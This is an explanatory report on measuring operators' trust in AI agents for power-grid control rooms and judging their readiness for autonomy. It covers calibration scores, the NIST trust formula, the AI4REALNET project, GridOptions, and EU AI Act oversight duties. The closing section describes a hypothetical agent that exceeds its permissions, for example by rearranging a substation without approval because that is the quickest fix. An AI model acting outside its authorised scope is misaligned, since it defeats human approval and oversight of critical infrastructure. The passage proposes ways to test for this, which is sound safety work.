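Acceptance should also be interpreted alongside how often operators check proposals. Two operators might accept the same 80 proposals out of 100. One ran all 100 through the simulator first, and the other ran only the 25 that looked risky. Their acceptance logs are identical, but the second operator took a risk by not checking the rest, which is better evidence of trust. This evidence is still indirect, because the first operator may have checked every proposal only because the rules required it.

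### Scoring calibration

Researchers have used "calibration" for two different comparisons. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, an early study defined it as the relation between people's reliance and a system's reliability, while Lee and Moray compared people's trust with the system's capability. Researchers can score reliance from a log of decisions, but to score trust they have to ask the operator questions.

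Suppose an agent is right in 80 of 100 decisions, and that overriding an error always succeeds while overriding a correct action always fails. An operator who accepts everything gets 80 right. A more selective operator who overrides 15 of the 20 errors and 5 of the 80 correct actions gets 90 right.

| | Operator accepts | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right (80) | 75 | 5 |
| Agent wrong (20) | 5 | 15 |

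She gets 75 + 15 = 90 right. Vereschak and colleagues call the five accepted errors overcompliance and the five rejected correct actions undercompliance. Only four of the papers they surveyed broke behaviour down this way, although the overall acceptance rate can be badly misleading without that breakdown.

The selective operator accepted 80 of 100 proposals, which matches the agent's accuracy, but this doesn't show that her reliance is calibrated. An operator who accepted 80 proposals at random would have the same acceptance rate. On average, he would accept 64 correct proposals and 16 errors, and override the other 4 errors. He would make 68 right decisions, compared with 80 if he had accepted everything.

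A better score is the acceptance rate for correct proposals minus the rate for incorrect ones. The simulator experiment would also use this score. The selective operator accepted 94% of correct proposals and 25% of incorrect ones, a gap of 69 percentage points. The gap is zero for the operator who accepts everything and, on average, for the one who accepts at random.

This score has to be read alongside the agent's accuracy. If the agent improved until it was right 99 times in 100 and the selective operator kept the same acceptance rates, she would get about 94 in 100 decisions right, compared with 99 for someone who accepted everything. She would have few errors left to catch but would still override one correct action in sixteen. Under these assumptions, her overrides introduce more errors than they correct once the agent's accuracy passes 92%.

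Real overrides are harder to judge. An operator may replace a sound proposal with another sound one, or a bad proposal with a worse one. Some mistakes also do far more harm than others. A control room should therefore record whether the agent was right, what happened after each override, and how much it mattered.

Questionnaires are poorly suited to measuring how well trust is calibrated, because nobody can say whether an agent that is right 80% of the time deserves a 4 or a 5 out of 7. Testers could avoid this problem by asking a question in the same units as the agent's performance, such as how many of the next 20 proposals an operator expects to work, once for calm weather and once for a storm. If she answers 19 both times, but the agent's record is 19 in calm weather and 12 in storms, her expectations are accurate for calm weather and far too high for storms. A single rating at the end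 of the week would not reveal this difference. An expectation isn't quite the same as a willingness to be vulnerable, but testers can check it against the agent's record, which they can't do with a rating out of 7.

### Bodily signals

Bodily measures are appealing because they can run continuously without interrupting the operator. Most rely on signs of stress. Under stress, the intervals between heartbeats usually vary less and sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better. If people who distrust a system are more stressed, these signals might reveal their distrust.

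The few papers in Vereschak and colleagues' survey that measured heart-rate variability or skin conductance found no relationship between either signal and trust. This is unsurprising, because both signals respond to stress, and an operator facing an outage will be under stress whatever she thinks of the agent.

Vereschak and colleagues think recordings of brain activity are more promising, because some evidence links trust to particular areas of the brain. But only two papers in their survey included such recordings. One barely explored the data, and the other used them mainly to build a preliminary model. Vereschak and colleagues also suggest looking at the path of a computer mouse, which can show hesitation, although its relationship with trust is still unknown.

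Gaze is easier to interpret as behaviour than as a sign of stress. An operator might look at an agent's display less often because she trusts the agent and feels less need to watch it, or because she is busy or bored. An eye tracker would give researchers a useful record of how much she monitors the agent, but they would still have to ask her why.

Researchers can validate any bodily signal as a measure of trust only by comparing it with what people say or do. For now, McGrath and colleagues' three questions would be more informative in a control room than a heart monitor.

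### Something at stake

Even a good measure can't detect trust in an experiment that gives people no reason to trust or distrust anything. Vereschak and colleagues identify three elements that definitions of trust share, and each has a consequence for the design of experiments:

- **Vulnerability.** Participants must have something to lose if they depend on the system and it fails.
- **Positive expectations.** They need some reason to think the system will help them. Previous studies suggest that it should be right at least 60–70% of the time, and Vereschak and colleagues note that even 80% would be too low in medicine.
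- **An attitude.** Trust doesn't always lead to action, so researchers can't infer it from behaviour alone.

Trust studies often don't make participants vulnerable. Twelve studies in the survey put nothing at stake, and only 20 of the 65 quantitative ones had real consequences for participants. Of those 20, twelve used money and three made people wait a few seconds after each wrong decision. Virtual consequences, such as lost points or a simulated car crash, were much more common. These may work if the simulation is absorbing enough, but participants know that researchers aren't allowed to hurt them. Participants in one simulated emergency evacuation rated the scenario's credibility at 1.5 out of 7.

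Vereschak and colleagues argue that an experiment measures confidence rather than trust if its participants aren't vulnerable. This applies to much of the evidence on trust in AI teammates. The people who read about Dawn, the imaginary data analyst, had no real book tour at stake. The studies that validated the Jian, Bisantz and Drury scale have the same weakness. Scharowski and colleagues' participants rated the failing car as very risky (89 out of 100), but the risk was to the pedestrian in the video.

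A simulator study with grid operators could create real stakes by paying a bonus for every week without a blackout and reducing it for each consumer who loses power. The bonus should be moderate, because people ignore very small bonuses and very large ones can put them under unhelpful pressure. Operators may also care about their professional reputation, so having colleagues review the session might motivate them more than money.

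Even with something at stake, the experiment would not resemble a control room. In 59% of the papers surveyed, participants had no previous experience of the system or the task. More than a third of the studies lasted an hour or less, which is too short to observe the growing relationship that Marot and colleagues had in mind. Only two papers studied groups, and both used pairs, so almost none of this research could detect how operators on the same shift influence one another's trust.

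### The NIST formula

The most ambitious attempt to combine perceptions of an AI system into one number came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, a draft NIST report, proposed that

trust = user trust potential × perceived system trustworthiness

User trust potential is how inclined a person is to trust AI, given their personality, experience and so on. Perceived system trustworthiness is itself a product:

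perceived system trustworthiness = user experience × perceived technical trustworthiness

User experience mostly means how easy the system is to use. Perceived technical trustworthiness covers nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. Each has a pertinence (how much it matters in the situation) and a sufficiency (whether the system has enough of it). The formula multiplies the two for each characteristic and adds the nine results.

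To find the pertinence, a user rates the importance of each characteristic, and the formula divides each rating by the total so that the weights add up to 1. In the draft's example, a doctor in a critical care unit gives explainability, safety and accountability 10 out of 10 and privacy only 2. Her ratings total 65, so explainability has a weight of 10/65, or 0.15. (Accuracy, which she rates at 9, should have a weight of 0.14, but the draft prints 0.12.)

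Sufficiency is the measured value of a characteristic divided by the perceived risk, so a riskier task demands a better system. Suppose a grid operator cares only about accuracy, reliability and explainability, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The agent's measured values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and she puts the risk at 1. Perceived technical trustworthiness is then

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70

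If user experience is 0.9 and an operator's trust potential is 0.8, her trust is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.70, or about 0.50. Stanton and Jensen treat this as the probability that she will trust the agent with the task.

If the operator puts the risk at 0.5 instead of 1, every sufficiency doubles and her trust rises to 1.01, which is impossible for a probability. The draft doesn't fix a scale for risk or sufficiency and lists both as open research questions. It presents the equation as illustrative and calls for further research on the relationships between its parts.

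The formula only partly matches the three criteria. It includes reliability, and its explainability term covers the part of credibility that Marot and colleagues emphasised, but it has no term for honesty or for a working relationship. The formula adds up nine characteristics, so a very accurate agent can make up for poor explanations, as in the consultants' trust equation, whereas Marot and colleagues require every criterion to be high.

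NIST withdrew the draft on January 4, 2023, in a notice that gives no reason and names no replacement. The idea that the importance of each characteristic depends on the task is still a good one, and researchers could test the rest by having operators rate several agents on each part of the formula and, separately, on overall trust. If multiplying the parts predicted overall trust no better than a simple average, there would be no reason to use the formula.

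## Deciding when an agent is ready for operational use

To decide whether to install an agent and what it may do without asking, a grid company needs both good measurements of the agent and a rule for combining them. The trust equation uses a sum and the 2021 paper uses minimums, so the same agent can pass under one rule and fail under the other.

### Adding up scores or setting minimums

Suppose a company scores three agents from 1 to 10 on reliability, credibility and intimacy, and gives each a self-orientation of 2. One agent, the overconfident one, relieves most overloads and fits in well with the operators, but reports high confidence even in its worst proposals. Another, the newcomer, has done well in every test, but no operator has worked with it yet. The third, the balanced agent, is mediocre on all three criteria.

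| Agent | Reliability | Credibility | Intimacy | Trust equation | At least 5 on each? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 9 | 3 | 8 | 20 / 2 = 10 | No |
| Newcomer | 8 | 7 | 3 | 18 / 2 = 9 | No |
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 / 2 = 8.5 | Yes |

The balanced agent ranks last under the trust equation, but it is the only one that passes if the company requires at least 5 on each criterion.

The minimum is the better measure for the overconfident agent. This agent makes few bad proposals, but the operator has to find them, and its confidence reports make her less likely to check them. Raising its reliability from 9 to 10 would reduce the number of bad proposals but wouldn't help her spot those that remain.

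A new agent that meets the minimums for reliability and credibility will still fail on intimacy, which takes time to develop. A company that applied all three minimums before installation would therefore reject every new agent. It could instead let operators practise with the agent in a simulator first, or limit the initial intimacy test to whether the agent takes account of their workload.

Requiring a minimum score on each criterion also compounds measurement errors. Suppose an agent is good enough on all three, but each test wrongly fails a good agent one time in ten. If the errors are independent, the agent has a 0.9³ chance of passing all three tests, or about 73%, so the company would reject it more than a quarter of the time. That is a reason to set minimums only for qualities that strength in other areas can't make up for, and to measure those qualities especially accurately.

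### A threshold that depends on the job

*Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (Hunt, Baber and colleagues, 2023) proposes a rule for teams of people and robots. "Satisficing" means settling for good enough. Each member, human or robot, keeps a running estimate of every teammate's capability (whether the teammate suits the task), predictability (whether it acts in a way that fits the team's goals and the situation) and integrity (whether its actions support the team and its principles). A mission can proceed effectively once the necessary combination of estimates reaches a threshold, which varies with the situation.

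The moving threshold improves on both rules in the table, since a company could accept an agent for a single overload on a calm day but not for a storm. It doesn't solve the problem of compensation, though, because the "necessary combination" could be an average or a set of minimums. Suppose the company averages the three scores in the table and requires 5.5 in calm weather and 6.5 in a storm. All three agents pass in calm weather, but only the overconfident agent passes in the storm, with an average of 6.7, although a storm is when the operator most needs to believe what the agent reports. If the company instead required at least 5 on each score in calm weather and 7 in a storm, the balanced agent would pass in calm weather and no agent would pass in the storm.

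Averaging capability, predictability and integrity is also a poor fit for this model because it would count capability three times. Hunt and colleagues derive predictability partly from capability, and integrity partly from predictability.

One working hypothesis is that the least trusted member of a team limits trust in the whole team. This weakest-link rule applies to the team's members, not to the three qualities of reliability, credibility and intimacy, and it covers only the members needed for a given job. Suppose an operator trusts her team's grid agent but not its wind forecaster. She could let the agent relieve an overload caused by a broken line, but she should hesitate over a remedy that works only if the wind drops, because it relies on the forecaster. Testing the grid agent alone would not reveal this difference.

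This model treats integrity as a property of each action rather than of the agent's character, so nobody has to guess the agent's goals. Checking how often an agent chooses its vendor's power station follows the same approach. Hunt and colleagues propose a model and an experiment but give no evidence that teams using their threshold make better decisions.

### What AI4REALNET measures

AI4REALNET, a European project with a budget of about €4 million that runs from October 2023 to March 2027, is the fullest current attempt to test agents for control rooms. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes the jobs it covers. On the power grid, an assistant recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines. On the railway, software reschedules trains after a delay or a fault. In air traffic, an assistant helps supervisors decide when to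 split or merge sectors of airspace, which they now do without an integrated support tool.

According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which summarises the AI4REALNET project's work up to September 2025, the researchers have defined 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. During the tests, software agents simulate cyberattacks and failures. The researchers also have protocols for measuring operators' trust, workload and experience of the interface. The project's *Evaluation and test protocols* describes two validation campaigns that are to produce all the results.

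The indicators cover more than the three criteria, and the project doesn't group them by those criteria, but the main areas correspond roughly as follows.

| Criterion | Nearest areas in AI4REALNET |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Robustness, and recovery after a simulated attack or failure |
| Credibility | Transparency, explainability and estimates of uncertainty |
| Intimacy | Workload, usability, and how people and software learn from each other |

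The recovery measures go beyond the 2021 competition, in which a blackout ended the scenario. Suppose a cyberattack reduces the share of overloads that each of two agents relieves from 90% to 60%. One agent returns to 90% after ten minutes and the other after six hours. The agents look equally robust if testers measure only the size of the fall, but an operator would much rather have the one that recovers quickly.

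Trust is measured separately here rather than calculated by adding up the other measurements. This is sensible because it lets researchers compare operators' trust with the agent's performance. If both fell during a simulated attack and recovered afterwards, the operators' trust would be reasonably well calibrated. If only performance fell, they would be trusting the agent too much.

Having so many indicators again raises the problem of how to combine them. Suppose a company turned all 62 into pass-or-fail tests, and a good agent had a 99% chance of passing each. If the results were independent, it would pass all 62 only 54% of the time. Averaging would be too lenient, because an agent with full marks on 61 indicators and zero on the last would average 98.4%, even if the zero was for ignoring an order to stop. A company would do better to set minimums for a few indicators and use the rest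 to compare the agents that meet them. Choosing those few means judging what operators can't do without, and a longer list of indicators doesn't make that easier.

The project is still some way from judging whether any agent is ready for operational use. In the February 2026 presentation *AINETUS*, Bessa (2026) described a set of open-source tools that includes reinforcement-learning agents, an interface for operators and software that predicts an agent's failures. The team planned to combine the components on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026, with further releases in September 2026 and March 2027. Neither this presentation nor the CORDIS summary includes results from operators.

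### What GridOptions leaves to the operator

GridOptions has already gone into a control room, with much less authority than the agents in the competition had. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, most of whom come from the Dutch grid company TenneT and from Artelys, describe their tool in *GridOptions Tool*. It recommends changes to the grid's connections that should prevent overloads later that day or the next. There are far too many combinations of such changes for a person to search.

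The tool weighs security against the complexity of each plan. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, who also work partly at TenneT and Artelys, give a more exact list of what grid companies care about in such plans. It has four items:

- the heaviest load on any line, assuming that the grid may lose any single element
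- the "topological depth", roughly how far the layout moves from the normal one
- the number of switching actions
- the time that the grid spends away from its normal layout

Usually, no single plan is best on all four goals. Suppose one plan needs a single switching action and leaves the busiest line at 98% of its limit, another needs three actions and leaves it at 91%, and a third needs seven and leaves it at 84%. An operator might choose any of these, depending on how much spare capacity she wants and how many changes she is willing to manage. A plan that needed five actions and left the line at 93% would be pointless, because the three-action plan is simpler and safer. Software can discard that plan without knowing her priorities, but it needs a rule for trading one goal against another to choose among the other three.

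GridOptions applies evaluative AI by showing operators several plans with their advantages and disadvantages. The operator decides whether to use any of them, and people carry out every action. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call this "AI-assisted full human control", the most cautious of the three ways of working in their framework. In joint decision-making, the operator and the agent can both make decisions and act, and each needs information about what the other is doing. In full AI-based control, the operator directs simple functions that run on their own. If a fault occurs, the system must be able to return control to her at whatever level of detail she needs.

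Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that GridOptions' users may move to a more advanced mode only after the current version has "sufficiently demonstrated reliability, robustness, and explainability". Much like the 2021 rule, this sets a minimum for each of three qualities, and it suits a tool whose mistakes an operator can still catch. But they don't give a number for "sufficiently". They also acknowledge that the tool still needs ways to quantify its uncertainty, robustness and reliability, so the rule depends on measurements that aren't ready yet.

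Explainability is also a weak substitute for credibility in this rule, because a clear explanation can be false. They also suggest that the tool could alert operators when it recommends an action that nobody has seen before. This would do more for credibility, because operators would know that past experience is a poor guide to the proposal.

### Why a good record in the control room can mislead

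Everyday use can make GridOptions look readier for more autonomy than it is, because operators filter its plans. Suppose they receive a recommended plan on each of 300 days, reject 30 and carry out the other 270, all of which work. The log would contain no failures, but if 15 of the rejected plans would have overloaded a line, the tool would have failed on 5% of days if left to itself.

To correct for this, the company would have to run the rejected plans through a simulator. It would also need to record which plan the tool would have chosen on its own, since an operator who picks the best of several plans adds her judgement even when she rejects none of them.

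Operators' reasons for rejecting a plan are valuable too. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed topologies (layouts of the grid's connections) to an operator and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the answers into constraints for the software. This is among the most practical recent work with operators because it can reveal requirements that engineers had left out of the model. But it measures whether operators would accept a plan, not whether the plan would have worked. Some rejections may come from habit, and software constrained by all of them could never propose a good but unfamiliar remedy.

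Viebahn et al. (2025) evaluated the tool's user experience. Such an evaluation can reveal a confusing screen or a comparison that takes too long to read, both of which would undermine an operator's control. Good results would not show that the plans are reliable, which would require other tests.

Even a complete record takes a long time to build. To show with 95% confidence that a tool works at least 99% of the time, a company needs 299 successes in a row, or about ten months at one plan a day. If it allows for one failure, it needs 473 plans. To show 99.9%, it needs nearly 3,000 successes in a row, which would take more than eight years. A major software update could make much of this evidence out of date. Simulation is much faster, but it can't reveal failures caused by something the simulator leaves out.

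This arithmetic supports a gradual approach. A company could first let the tool act alone on a narrow type of overload that occurs often, is easy to simulate and does little harm if the remedy fails. Success with that overload wouldn't justify letting the tool act alone in a storm.

### Readiness and trust in space

Space agencies have faced the same decision with spacecraft that must act before operators on Earth can respond. NASA developed technology readiness levels in the 1970s, and the scale now runs from 1, the least mature, to 9, for systems proven in real missions. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes a scale for autonomous systems that adds trust as a second dimension. A group from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office developed this scale.

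Hobbs and colleagues argue that maturity alone is not enough because autonomy transfers authority from a person to software. Older readiness levels were based on the assumption that a person was in control, with values and an understanding of the context that the machine lacked. When software makes the decision, that assumption no longer holds. They add that several groups have to trust the system, including the engineers who test it, the operators who decide when to use it and the people who depend on its results. For example, a grid agent might satisfy its developers but still alarm the operators.

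A technically mature system can also fail because people switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues describe research in which a pilot said that pilots would probably turn off an automated system after it made a single mistake. In other research, frequent false alarms led pilots to deactivate critical alarm systems. A readiness test without users would miss this kind of failure.

Trustworthiness can be defined as a system's competence relative to the authority it has and the consequences of what it might do. For a control room, this definition is more useful than treating trustworthiness as a fixed property. By that standard, the same software could be trustworthy as an adviser but not as a controller. A certificate of readiness should therefore name the actions the agent may take and the conditions under which it may take them.

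The US military's risk matrix, which Hobbs and colleagues reproduce, combines measurements in another way, by rating each hazard on its probability and severity. A frequent but negligible failure and an improbable but catastrophic one are both medium risks. A catastrophic hazard can't fall below medium unless engineers eliminate it. The matrix is therefore better than Rabanser and colleagues' average severity, which can make a rare disaster look like a small problem. But it doesn't set how much risk to accept, and Hobbs and colleagues note that the acceptable risk of failure may differ between missions.

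### A pass mark that follows from the stakes

A company could work out a pass mark for each job by comparing the harm from failures with the cost of human review. Let a be the agent's failure rate when it acts alone and b the failure rate when an operator reviews its proposals. Let H be the harm from one failure and c the cost of one review, both in minutes of an operator's time. Acting alone is better if the extra harm is smaller than the time saved:

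(a − b) × H < c

which means that the agent's failure rate has to satisfy

a < b + c/H

Suppose a review takes five minutes and reduces the failure rate to 0.2%. If a failure does as much harm as wasting 100 minutes, the agent may act alone with a failure rate of up to 5.2%. If a failure is as bad as wasting 10,000 minutes, the limit falls to 0.25%, just above the 0.2% rate with review. An agent that fails 1% of the time is therefore ready to act alone in the first case, but its failure rate is four times the limit in the second.

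The calculation is rough. It leaves out the practice operators lose when an agent takes over, and it treats all failures in a job as equally bad. People would also disagree about how to estimate H for a regional blackout. Even so, the calculation shows why a single pass mark for "the agent" makes little sense, and it requires the company to state its assumptions where others can dispute them.

The formula also gives a reason to measure human review honestly. If operators approve nearly everything without looking, b is almost equal to a, and the review takes time without making the grid safer. It might then be better to improve the review than to remove it.

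### Defence toolkits and the EU's AI Act

The European Defence Agency's 2025 work on trustworthy AI includes an annex on toolkits and frameworks. It covers commercial and open-source tools for testing how well AI systems resist deliberate attacks, as well as wider packages such as IABG's safeAI-kit. A grid company, for example, could use such tools to test an agent against false sensor readings. The tools can measure how often the attack succeeds, but the company still has to decide what success rate it will accept.

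The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including safety components in the supply of electricity. Article 14 requires providers to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Neither article sets a numerical pass mark for the agent or for the people who oversee it.

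These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had moved the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including electricity supply, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Whether a planning tool counts as a safety component may depend on how a company uses it. For GridOptions, Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a comprehensive risk assessment as the first step.

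*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes language-model agents that run simulations for grid planners, and treats human oversight as a requirement of the Act. The paper also calls for a traceable record of what the agents did and access controls based on each user's role. The project has built a first connection between agents and a grid simulator, but its evaluation is planned and not yet done.

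Whether a person can override an agent depends on the time available as well as the design. Mussi and colleagues use the "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If a line will disconnect at 15:00 and the remedy takes four minutes, the operator has to decide by 14:56. She has six minutes to check a proposal that arrives at 14:50, but only one minute if it arrives at 14:55, which may be too little time for her to make a real decision. GridOptions avoids this problem by planning hours ahead.

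A company could test oversight by inserting wrong proposals into simulator sessions and counting how many the operators stop before the deadline for a decision. If operators stop 19 out of 20 when they have six minutes to decide but only 8 out of 20 when they have one minute, the agent needs to send its proposals earlier, or the company needs another safeguard for urgent cases. The Act requires effective oversight, and these results would be better evidence of it than the presence of an override button.

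### When a capable agent exceeds its permission

A new agent may solve more problems than its predecessor but sometimes act outside its authorised scope. The developer could release it, on the view that better performance makes up for the lapses, or treat staying within scope as a minimum requirement and hold the agent back until it meets that requirement.

It matters in a control room that an agent stays within its scope, because human approval is useless if the agent doesn't wait for it. None of the three criteria clearly covers this. An agent could relieve overloads consistently, explain itself truthfully and interrupt only at good moments, yet still rearrange a substation without permission because that was the quickest fix. If the fix worked, it would count as a success in most reliability tests.

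If an agent only advises, the safest solution is not to connect it to the switches, so that it can't operate them. That protection is lost for any action the company later lets the agent take by itself. Before that happens, testers should give it cases where the best remedy is just outside its permissions, and count how often it acts anyway. Because an agent that acts without permission is most dangerous when it is good at everything else, they should score this separately and set a passing mark.
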